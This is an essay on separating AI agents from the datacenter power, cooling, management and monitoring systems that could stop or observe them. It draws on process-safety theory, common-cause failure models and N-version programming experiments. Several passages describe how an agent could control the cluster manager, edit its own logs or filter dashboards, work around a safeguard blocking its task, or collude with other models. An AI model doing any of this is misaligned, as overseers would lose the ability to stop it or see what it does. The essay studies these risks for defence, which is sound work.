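# Keeping AI agents from controlling the infrastructure that runs and monitors them

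## What runs and watches an AI datacenter, and what separation means

A datacenter is a building or group of buildings that supplies computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. An AI datacenter holds racks of specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), on which companies train AI models and run them for customers. Software operates most of the datacenter. It assigns jobs to machines, sets pump speeds and restarts servers that stop responding. Human staff choose the targets, handle exceptions and make physical repairs.

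Some companies now give part of this work to AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps, with limited human direction. An agent itself needs a machine to run on, and that machine may be part of the cluster (a group of servers working as one system) that the agent manages. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the announcement of a coding model, describes staff using early versions of the model to "manage its own deployment", and the released model adjusting the size of GPU clusters as traffic surged during its launch. OpenAI does not say that those clusters were serving the model, though it is hard to read the passage another way. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) uses an agent to diagnose faults on its own production clusters, and the agent's investigations are read-only.

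An agent's control over the infrastructure that runs it matters because people may one day need to stop the agent or find out what it has been doing. The switches and instruments for doing this are in the same building as the agent, and software controls many of them. Whether they can be kept out of the agent's reach depends on what kind of device each one is and what controls it.

### From the grid connection to the chip

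*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on AI datacenters and the power grid, puts the size of AI training campuses at 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, with 2-gigawatt sites already partly running. Power enters through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and then passes through circuit breakers, which automatically cut off a circuit that carries too much current. A power shelf in each rack converts the supply to the direct current that servers use. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load until backup generators start. The utility controls the grid side, while the site's electrical staff and their power management software read the site's meters and can open many of its breakers remotely.

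Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. In the newest racks, a coolant distribution unit pumps liquid coolant past the chips and transfers the heat to a second water loop, which runs to chillers or cooling towers. The building management system (BMS), the software and controllers that run a building's cooling, ventilation and related equipment, controls the pumps, valves and fans. It mostly does this by adjusting them until sensor readings match a setpoint, a target such as a coolant temperature. Facility engineers choose the setpoints and write the sequences for starting, stopping and handling faults.

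Breakers, pumps, chillers and their controllers are operational technology (OT), while servers and networks are information technology (IT). Separate teams have traditionally managed the two. NVIDIA (2026), in a post on its datacenter management software, says liquid cooling requires these teams to coordinate, since a leak may require the IT team to stop workloads and the OT team to close valves. The research firm S&P Global (2026) says buyers are also starting to require that building management, electrical power management and datacenter monitoring, which used to be separate domains, converge.

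A large site has several computer networks. The fastest one links GPUs to one another during a job, and others carry storage traffic and administrators' ordinary work. A separate out-of-band network exists only to manage equipment and should work even when the main network does not. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a design for its B300 machines in which the out-of-band network connects to the management ports of servers, switches, storage and the power units in the racks.

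Despite its name, an out-of-band network can share some physical equipment with other traffic. In the B300 design, it joins the aggregation switches as a virtual network, which software keeps separate from the other traffic on those switches. For the newer Rubin generation, NVIDIA lists the storage, ordinary management and out-of-band networks as segments of a single Ethernet fabric. This separation keeps ordinary users away from the management ports, but it protects less against a failure or misconfiguration of the shared switches, which can affect several segments at once.

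The management controller (BMC, for baseboard management controller), at the far end of the out-of-band network, is a small separate computer on a server board that can power, restart and reprogram the server. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as trusted components that allow remote control even when the system is shut down. Their firmware, the software stored in a device that starts it and runs its hardware, has access to all of the server's resources and runs outside the operating system's control, according to guidance from CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. It also runs before the firmware that boots the machine. NSA (2023) warned that operators often overlook these controllers' defenses. An intruder who gained control of one could switch off security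 features, alter data on attached storage or spread disruptive instructions across a network. The agencies recommended, among other measures, putting BMC connections on their own virtual network.

In NVIDIA's software for its B200 and B300 systems, the firmware layer takes commands largely from one program, the cluster manager, which runs on two servers called head nodes. According to NVIDIA, the cluster manager installs operating systems, updates firmware, configures networks, checks the health of machines, sets power profiles, and monitors and controls leaks. One of the networks in NVIDIA's GB200 racks is there to give this program access to the out-of-band interface of every component in the rack. One program can therefore control layers that look separate on a diagram.

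A coolant leak shows how the parts affect one another. Under NVIDIA's recommended procedure, a BMC that detects liquid in a compute tray (one of the flat server units in a rack) starts a shutdown timer and notifies the cluster manager. If the cluster manager detects a rack-level leak, it immediately cuts the power shelf's output and notifies the BMS, which then opens the rack's breakers and closes the coolant valves in both directions. If the BMS's own sensors detect the leak first, the BMS opens the breakers and closes the valves without needing anything from the server side, and notifies the cluster manager. For a leak along a row, the BMS cuts power to every rack in the row and shuts down the row's coolant unit.

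### Sensors, logs and dashboards

The monitoring layer measures all this equipment and records what happens to it. Temperature, flow and leak sensors feed the BMS. Meters report power, BMCs report the state of the hardware, and programs on the servers report how heavily the chips are used and which errors they produce. Logs record events and commands, including commands from AI agents. Dashboards chart this data for the staff on shift.

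What could corrupt a measurement depends on where it comes from. Converge Digest describes an NVIDIA service that places a small program on each server to stream data on power draw, heat and memory faults to a cloud service. (The industry also calls such a program an "agent", though it is not an AI agent.) The program's readings pass through the server it reports on. A BMC's readings come from a different computer on the same board, and a leak sensor beside the pipes reports to the BMS without going through a server. Comparing these sources can expose a false reading, as long as no single program can alter all of them.

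A reading also needs a description of what it measures. NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide*, written for the contractors who connect a BMS to NVIDIA's software, gives the example of 32.5, which could be a coolant temperature in degrees or a valve position in percent. Under NVIDIA's rules, only the BMS may publish these descriptions, and the hub that passes messages between the two sides should reject any that come from elsewhere. The BMS also publishes a timestamp every ten seconds so that the software at the other end can tell whether a quiet channel means that nothing has changed or that the BMS has gone down.

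AI is now used in this layer as well. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets*, describes a platform from October 2026 that combines measurements from GPUs, networks and storage and uses AI models to interpret them. With thousands of machines to watch, this is probably the only practical way to use the data. But staff then see part of the datacenter through a model's interpretation, so the raw readings need to remain available to anyone who doubts it.

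### Reading, recommending and commanding

An agent connected to these systems can have different levels of authority. It may only read measurements, it may recommend actions for a person or another system to decide on, or it may issue commands that equipment carries out without a further decision.

Reading is by far the most common form of access on the facility side. According to NVIDIA's guide for BMS contractors, roughly 99% of data goes to passive readers, such as dashboards and archives. The remainder includes cases where an AI agent calculates a better coolant temperature and sends it to the BMS as a "setpoint request". Under the guide, the BMS decides whether to apply the request. NVIDIA "highly" recommends, but does not require, that the BMS check each request against minimum and maximum values and a limit on how fast the setting may change. If the agent stops communicating or sends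 a value out of range, the BMS should return to a safe default. The guide also calls for a way for operators to disable AI control, and for the BMS to disable it automatically when conditions go outside their limits.

In practice, a request can work almost like a command. If a BMS automatically applies every request within the limits, the agent is in command within those limits. An agent has nearly as much control if an engineer approves its recommendations every time without looking. The guide also includes a stronger kind of request, in which server-side software asks the BMS to isolate a leaking rack and NVIDIA expects the BMS to do so.

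*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes separate agents for placing workloads, managing power, controlling cooling and routing optical links. Before any action takes effect, a digital twin (a simulation of the site) tests how it would affect the physical equipment. The twin is also software, and the design recalibrates it by comparing its predictions with measurements from the site, so its value as a safeguard depends on who can alter those measurements.

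These permissions don't cover the effects an agent has on the plant just by using computers. An agent that schedules jobs can warm up a hall without access to the BMS. The effect can be large because the GPUs in a big training job work in sync and pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, reports that an NVIDIA H100 chip's power draw drops by 80% almost instantly at such a pause, and a modern job may involve 50,000 chips. According to *From Barrier to Bridge*, the same abrupt change appears at the power distribution units, the substation and the grid connection. Faster power oscillations add stress on transformers and can set off resonance in rotating machinery.

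Cooling systems react slowly. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) describes how the uneven demands of language models overwhelm cooling controls, causing temperatures to overshoot and hot spots to form. Many sites run computing and cooling as separate control loops, which helps keep permissions apart but makes it harder to anticipate surges of heat. The paper proposes coordinating the two.

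These papers study ordinary workloads that were not meant to cause harm. They show that computing can disturb power and cooling without sending commands to either system, but they don't establish how much damage a badly chosen workload could do before existing protections activate. *EasyRider* suggests one way to limit the effect. Its prototype power supply spreads the 80% drop over tens of seconds at the grid connection, and this kind of limit applies whichever program scheduled the job.

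### What separation is for

Separation here means arranging equipment and permissions so that an agent, or a fault in the systems it runs on, cannot also disable whatever contains it. This guards against three losses.

The most obvious risk is losing the ability to stop the agent. Staff can cancel its job, power down its server through the BMC, cut the rack's power shelf or open a breaker. Doing any of these remotely relies on software, and an agent that controls the cluster manager would have some control over several of them. Opening the breaker by hand avoids that problem, but it only helps if the agent is running in that hall and nowhere else.

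Staff could also lose an accurate view of what the agent is doing. If the agent can edit its own logs or choose which readings reach the dashboard, staff may have a working off switch but not know they need to use it. This can happen without any deception, for example when an agent shuts down a logging service to free memory.

A datacenter also depends on its physical plant, which supplies power and cooling. Overheating, water in the wrong place or badly timed power switching can wreck expensive equipment and injure the people who work around it. These failures can also take down the monitoring and shutdown systems, which need power and cooling too.

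Protecting against one of these losses can make another more likely. Software allowed to cut power to a rack within moments is a good defense against leaks, but it is also one more program that can switch off the monitoring servers. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposed system for confining dangerous AI models, concentrates on observing a model and tightening its isolation on demand. The plant is partly expendable in this design, since the most drastic setting destroys the cooling and other physical infrastructure along with the machines.

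### A boiler and its safeguards

Industries that handle pressure, heat and toxic chemicals have worked on a related problem for decades, and they call this work process safety. A steam boiler can illustrate its main ideas. A burner heats water in a closed steel vessel, which bursts if the pressure gets too high.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boiler normally runs at a pressure of 10 bar. The control system, the equipment that keeps a process at its normal settings, reads a pressure sensor and adjusts the fuel to hold that pressure. At 11 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator has some minutes to find the cause and cut the fuel.

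At 12 bar, the safety instrumented system (SIS) acts. It consists of sensors, a controller and a final device (here, a fuel shutoff valve), all separate from the control system. It is designed to bring the boiler to a safe state, not to keep the steam flowing. If the pressure still reaches 13 bar, a relief valve opens. The simplest kind is a disc held shut by a spring, which needs no software or electricity to let steam escape once the steam pushes harder than the spring.

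A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident by itself, regardless of what the other safeguards do. The SIS and the relief valve both qualify if they are properly sized and maintained. The alarm is less certain to qualify, because it counts only if the operator has time to respond and can cut the fuel without using the equipment that has just failed. Engineers use several layers because any one of them will sometimes fail. This approach, called layered protection, works to the extent that the layers do not fail together.

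That condition is independence, which means that the failure of one layer does not make the failure of another more likely. If the builder saved money by connecting the control system, the alarm and the SIS to one pressure sensor, and that sensor stuck at 10 bar, the control system would keep the fuel on, the alarm would stay silent and the SIS would do nothing, leaving only the relief valve. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one event or flaw that disables several safeguards at once.

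Diversity means using different technologies, suppliers or physical principles so that one fault does not defeat every layer. Two safety controllers of the same model share any programming mistakes, even if they are in different rooms with their own sensors and wiring. The relief valve doesn't share those mistakes because it uses a spring and has no software. But different kinds of devices can still fail together. If a single pipe leads to both the SIS sensor and the relief valve, scale from the water can block it and disable both.

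Some of the datacenter's safeguards look weaker under these definitions. The BMS's limits on setpoint requests protect against a bad request from an agent, provided the agent cannot change the limits, but they don't protect against a fault in the BMS itself, because they run inside it. The two routes for handling a leaking rack start from different sensors but use the same breakers and valves. The closest equivalent to the relief valve is probably the fuse, which melts when too much current passes through it. Many large breakers do a similar job with an electronic trip unit, which relies on firmware.

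A bigger problem with the comparison is that process safety usually treats failures as accidents. It developed to deal with worn parts, design errors and human mistakes. But an AI agent might work around a safeguard that kept it from completing a task, and a human attacker might use an agent to do so. Attackers have already targeted a safety instrumented system directly, at a refinery in 2017.

Little published work deals with this exact question. Mickens and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, they were the first to detail what confining an AI would involve at the level of computer systems. They based their physical fail-safes on those in nuclear plants and aircraft, but their design is a proposal with no record of use. Most public information about the datacenter layers comes from vendors, especially NVIDIA, and describes how customers should set up the equipment, which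 may differ from what they do. Most of the evidence on whether separation works therefore comes from chemical plants, experiments on software, attacks on industrial controllers and ordinary outages. Evidence from accidents applies better to an agent that makes mistakes than to one that works against its safeguards.

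## The theory: why separate safeguards multiply and shared causes undo them

Process engineers use a standard method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. For each possible accident, the analyst estimates the frequency of an event that could lead to it, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010), a conference paper from the chemical industry, describes LOPA as a simplified tool for checking whether the safeguards bring a risk within the organization's limit, and for working out what to add if they don't.

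A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when needed. A PFD of 0.1 means it fails one time in ten.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose a valve downstream of the boiler in the previous section sticks shut about once in ten years, so that the steam has nowhere to go and the pressure climbs. That is 0.1 hazards a year. The control system should respond by cutting the fuel, with a PFD of 0.1. If it doesn't, an alarm should bring an operator who cuts the fuel by hand, also with a PFD of 0.1. The safety instrumented system (SIS) has a PFD of 0.01. Leaving out the relief valve, the expected number of accidents a year is

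0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000 years. These numbers are invented, but regulators do the same sum. SEPA's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance on environmental accidents at UK chemical sites, has an example in which a tank ruptures 0.0001 times a year, the wall around it fails to hold the spill one time in ten, and a further containment system also fails one time in ten. The whole contents then reach the river about once in a million years.

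Now suppose the control system and the alarm share a pressure sensor that has stuck at a normal reading. Neither layer works, so the calculation becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one accident in a thousand years. The risk is a hundred times higher, but the control room display looks the same as before. The original figure is wrong even when nobody knows whether the sensor is working. If the two layers fail one time in ten and always fail together, they count as a single layer and the answer is 0.0001, ten times the original figure.

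### What counts as a layer

So most of the skill in LOPA lies in deciding what to count. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, quote four tests from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries:

- **Specific:** the layer's purpose is to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event, whatever causes it.
- **Independent:** no common cause could disable it along with another layer that the analyst counts.
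- **Dependable:** its designers have dealt with both random breakdowns and systematic faults, such as programming errors.
- **Auditable:** staff can check regularly that it still works, for example with a test.

Chambers and Pearson worked for the UK's safety laboratory and safety regulator. Their examples come from studies that fuel companies submitted after the explosion at the Buncefield depot in December 2005, where a gasoline tank overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapor ignited. Many of the studies counted safeguards that fail these tests. Some listed an "independent alarm" and described the detector and the alarm, but not who would respond or how that person would stop the fuel. Others counted an alarm on the tank gauge as a safeguard in scenarios that began with the gauge failing.

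In one study, a second operator checked the first operator's reading of the tank level. The study assigned each operator an error rate of one in a thousand and multiplied the two to get a combined rate of one in a million. But people who work together at the same site tend to make related mistakes, and the official guidance warns that a second check may add little or nothing. Specialists at the regulator also considered one in a thousand a very low error rate even for a single operator.

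The rules allow an analyst to credit a control system with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most, and with no reduction if its own failure started the problem. Under the UK guidance for fuel tanks, the control system includes any alarms that run through it and the operators who respond to them. The boiler calculation is therefore valid only if the alarm has its own sensor and its own way of cutting the fuel.

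By the same reasoning, a datacenter's remote ways of stopping an agent would count as one layer in LOPA if they all go through the cluster manager.

Many cases are less clear. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) covers layers that are "almost" independent, which have separate components but share a supply of electricity, compressed air or cooling water. IEC 61511 allows a shared part if it is much less likely to fail than the rest of the layer. Chambers and Pearson think this could be hard to show, especially for systematic faults.

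### Partly shared failures

The beta-factor model covers the ground between fully independent and fully shared. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, beta, that disable its twin as well. Take two identical shutdown channels, either of which can stop the boiler, each with a PFD of 0.01. If they are independent, they fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If 5% of failures are shared, a simplified calculation gives

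(0.05 × 0.01) + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0005 + 0.0001 = 0.0006

which is six times worse. Most of the total now comes from the shared 5%. A third identical channel would only bring the figure down to 0.0005, and in this model no number of further copies can bring it any lower.

Until recently the oil and gas industry took its values for beta mostly from expert judgment and nuclear plants. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with staff there. They suggest raising beta from the industry handbook's 5% to 12% for valves that shut down a process, from 7% to 15% for fire and gas detectors, and from 5% to 20% for fire dampers. With a beta of 12%, the two channels above would fail together with probability 0.0013.

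Some of the installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, while others had far too many. This suggests that beta depends heavily on how a site chooses, houses and maintains its equipment, and that a figure from one industry is a poor estimate for another. No comparable figures for datacenter safeguards appear to exist.

### Voting, and the cost of needless trips

With several channels, a designer also has to decide how many must agree before the plant trips (shuts down automatically). In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can trip the plant. Two-out-of-two needs both, and two-out-of-three needs any two. For the table, we assume that each channel has a 0.01 probability of missing a real danger and the same probability of demanding a trip when nothing is wrong.

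| Arrangement | Fails to trip, channels independent | Fails to trip, 5% of failures shared | Trips needlessly, channels independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |

One-out-of-two is the least likely to miss a danger, but it trips needlessly twice as often as a single channel. Two-out-of-three does well on both counts but needs a third channel. It misses dangers three times as often as one-out-of-two when failures are independent, but only about 30% more often once some failures are shared. The plain beta factor is crude here because a fault may disable two channels and leave the third working. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* adds a correction factor for each voting arrangement. It comes from SINTEF, the Norwegian research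 institute where most of the work on the 12,000 notifications took place.

When a safeguard in a datacenter trips needlessly, it interrupts customers' work and long training runs and gives staff a reason to bypass it.

The voting rule also affects what a corrupted channel can do. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, someone who controls one channel can shut the plant down at will but cannot stop the other channel from tripping it. In two-out-of-two, that person can block every trip. In two-out-of-three, controlling one channel is not enough to force a trip or block one, as long as the other two work correctly.

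### Why separately designed systems fail together

The beta factor measures how often failures coincide but does not explain why. Shared sensors and power supplies are easy to understand as causes. It is less obvious why two programs would fail together when separate teams wrote them independently. Eckhardt and Lee explained this mathematically in a 1985 NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

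They imagined a large population of programmers all writing to the same specification. For any input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program gets x wrong. If you pick two of the programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because choosing one has no influence on the choice of the other. Over all the inputs that arise in use, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

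P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what multiplication predicts. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. So even programs written in complete isolation will usually fail together more often than multiplication predicts, because the same inputs are hard for everyone.

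Suppose two shutdown programs each miss 1% of dangerous situations. If each misses every kind of situation equally often, both miss the same situation with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now suppose 90% of situations are easy and neither program ever misses them, but each misses 10% of the rest. Each program still misses 1% overall, but both fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence that the programs fail independently.

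Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects majority voting, assuming programs that fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000, with a few inputs much harder than the others. A vote among five programs reduced failures by a factor of about 100, whereas independent failures would have given a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. They had to assume the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured a real one. They also showed that voting makes failure more likely on any input that more than half of the programmers get wrong, and that adding programs makes it more likely still.

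Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method now has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance becomes a covariance, which measures whether the two tend to find the same cases hard:

P(A and B both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance

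The covariance can be negative. If A's misses all fall in one tenth of situations and B's all fall in a different tenth, the two never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. In practice the covariance is usually positive, and *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports that in some software experiments it was far larger than the product of the two failure probabilities.

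The two best safeguards are not necessarily the best pair, because a weaker one may catch what the best one misses. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack on a network, and recommend measuring them separately for each type of attack. Even if the covariance is unknown, a pair in which either detector can raise the alarm will miss no more attacks of a given type than the better detector would alone.

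### What AI systems have in common

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, July 2026) applies this theory to software development, where AI models from one family may now write the code, defend it and test it for flaws. Standards for independent checking have relied on separate organizations, managers and budgets. Two companies can meet all those conditions and still license the same model. Ghanem argues that independence therefore has to be measured for each pair of systems.

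The proposed measure is the coincident-failure ratio:

ratio = (rate at which flaws get past both) ÷ (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate)

The tester measures how often the checker misses flaws that did not come from the builder. Suppose 20% of a builder's outputs are flawed, and the checker misses 10% of flaws planted by someone else. If the builder and checker fail independently, 2% of outputs will be flawed and get through. If 6% do, the ratio of the actual rate to the predicted rate is 3, and the checker is missing the builder's flaws three times as often as the planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a lower ratio means the checker is better at catching this builder's flaws than the planted ones.

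In a datacenter, the same test could compare how often a monitoring model misses an agent's own harmful commands with how often it misses harmful commands written by a person. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each kind of fault and measuring again whenever either model changes. The test cases should stay secret, because an adversary who knew them could prepare for them.

Ghanem lists six things that AI systems in different roles may share.

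| What two systems may share | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Training data | The same idea of what looks normal, and the same exposure to data that someone has poisoned |
| Base model | Nearly identical errors, and inputs that fool both |
| Training procedure and vendor | A checker that favors work resembling its own |
| Tools, prompts and reference sources | One planted instruction or wrong setting that reaches every role |
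| Method of checking | Common blind spots, if both rely on trained models and not on fixed rules or proofs |
| The standard they check against | Errors in a written specification that pass every check based on it |

Switching vendors deals with the third row and part of the second. Vendors usually have overlapping training data because they draw on the same public sources.

Ghanem acknowledges that the central claim, that models from one family fail together across all three roles, is still a hypothesis, and points to measurements on pairs of systems and to Knight and Leveson's earlier experiment with 27 programs written by people. Human reviewers don't automatically solve the problem. Ghanem expects people to judge less independently if they see the model's verdict before forming their own view, as with the second operator at the fuel tank.

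Some people would also count an agent's training as a safeguard, or as several, since developers use more than one technique to make models behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025), Dung and Mai asked whether these techniques fail under the same conditions. They start with a calculation like the one for the boiler. If ten techniques each failed one time in ten, and did so independently, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures were perfectly correlated, using all ten would be no safer than using one.

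Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions include a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, several models that collude, and tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce. They found that three of the cheaper techniques share almost all their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favors the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI model does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai think these techniques overlap because all three fit into the usual way of building language models.

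Debate and representation engineering were a more promising pair. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering is a method for finding and changing the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Only one of the seven conditions, a model generalizing from its training in a dangerous way, clearly makes both fail. Nobody has yet shown that the two work together in a leading model.

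The comparison is based on argument rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls applied after training. Still, it is a good reason not to multiply the techniques' failure probabilities together. In LOPA terms, an agent's training would count as one layer at most, and it would have trouble passing the tests for dependability and auditability.

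### When someone is looking for the weakness

The calculations so far assume that hazards occur at random, but an opponent can choose when to act. A PFD of 0.01 can mean that a safeguard is out of order 1% of the time, or about three and a half days a year. A valve that sticks at random has a one in a hundred chance of doing so during that time, but a person who knows when the safeguard will be out of order can wait until then.

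An attacker can also choose which situation the shutdown programs face. In the example with easy and hard situations, the two programs failed together in 0.1% of all dangerous situations but in 1% of the hard ones, and an attacker has no reason to present an easy one. If some rare situation defeats both programs every time, its rarity gives no protection once an attacker has found it.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks, although some security specialists conclude that they don't. They point out that people once made the same objection about software bugs, because a bug produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. But nobody knows when those conditions will next occur, so the failures are still uncertain to the user. Similarly, attackers may know exactly what they are doing, but the system's owner doesn't know who will attack, when,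 or through which flaw. Probability here expresses how strongly the owner believes something, and its main use is to compare designs and expose the assumptions behind them.

This is a convincing defense of using probability, but it doesn't justify the numbers. The covariance formula averages over the attacks that occur, and Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that attackers control that mix. They also say that past data is close to useless for predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government. A PFD taken from maintenance records describes how often equipment breaks down, not how well it resists someone trying to defeat it.

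How much redundancy helps depends on what the attacker has to do. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers that direct traffic to internet addresses, any one of which was meant to be enough to keep the service going. Fires and floods at different sites are close to independent, so losing all 13 by accident is extremely unlikely. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each server faces about 13 times the work of attacking one. But if all 13 run software with the same defect, attacking them all takes little extra work. And if corrupting one server is enough to mislead the others, having 13 gives the attacker more places to start. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini study the same problem for the small computers inside equipment, and model the adversary's effort and supply-chain risks.

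An AI agent may fall somewhere between the stuck valve and the attacker. An agent that sends a wrong command by mistake creates a hazard much like an equipment fault. But an agent that keeps trying different ways to finish a blocked task is searching for a way past the safeguard, even if it has no wish to defeat it, and will use the first one that works. Failure rates for random faults would then understate the risk, for the same reason they do with a human attacker.

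### Safeguards that software cannot change

Some safeguards, such as the boiler's relief valve, give an opponent who works through software very little to attack because they take no commands. In a related argument about AI, Ghanem says that someone who corrupts the model behind several AI systems also corrupts every check that runs on it, so the only control that survives is a means of stopping the process from outside. This could be a simple watchdog with fixed rules. Checks based on fixed rules or mathematical proofs also avoid the models' blind spots, but they only cover the faults they were written to find.

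Process industries prefer simple physical measures for their reliability. According to SEPA's guidance, a containment system that relies on pumps may have a higher probability of failure on demand (PFD) than one that relies on gravity, because pumps break down and lose power. A safeguard that needs electronics can still be separate from routine controls. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN in Switzerland, which has a redundant safety system that can shut equipment down independently of the routine control system.

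Physical devices can still fail from a shared cause. Hauge and colleagues suggest a beta of 11% for pressure relief valves, about the same as for electronically controlled shutdown valves. Two valves of the same make can corrode in the same way, or a maintenance crew can make the same mistake on both. A physical safeguard can also be too small for the accident. In 2008, an electrical fault at CERN's Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis.

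The argument for physical safeguards is strongest for protecting the plant and for cutting power to a machine, where a temperature, pressure or current reading is enough to show that something is wrong. The argument is much weaker for monitoring an agent, because deciding whether a command was harmful usually takes software, and increasingly another AI model. Protection then depends on whether differently designed systems fail on different cases.

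## Experiments on whether different designs fail differently

Software engineers have long tried to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program. The method, called N-version programming, runs several versions on the same inputs and uses the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, simpler two-program forms were in service. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways ran pairs of programs for its signals, which turned red on any disagreement. These systems relied on the two programs rarely making the same mistake, an assumption no experiment had properly tested.

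### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson ran the first rigorous test, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two US universities the same specification for a small missile defense program. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project.

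Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, since a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 values each one produced with those from a heavily tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

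Some overlap would occur by chance even among independent programs. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance that exactly one fails is calculated the same way, and the remaining probability is the chance that two or more fail. At the failure rates in the experiment, that would happen on about 126 inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations higher. A count 2.33 standard deviations higher would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

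About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs that the second failed on. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced programmer made several of them.

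Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the students who wrote the programs had followed too casual a process, and that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which they had found very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had not tested whether programs fail independently. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so a count of identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since examined 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and had also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on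 this question.

Their reply does, however, contain good evidence that voting works, and they had not claimed it was useless. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three, voting by majority, failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, an average group would have failed on about one.

### The same task for AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI agents in place of the students. They used five coding products (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models between them, and asked each model for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 configurations. The specification, the 200-test screen and the million random inputs followed the original. Forty-eight programs passed the screen,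 and most of the other 21 attempts produced no usable program.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more would fail, if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

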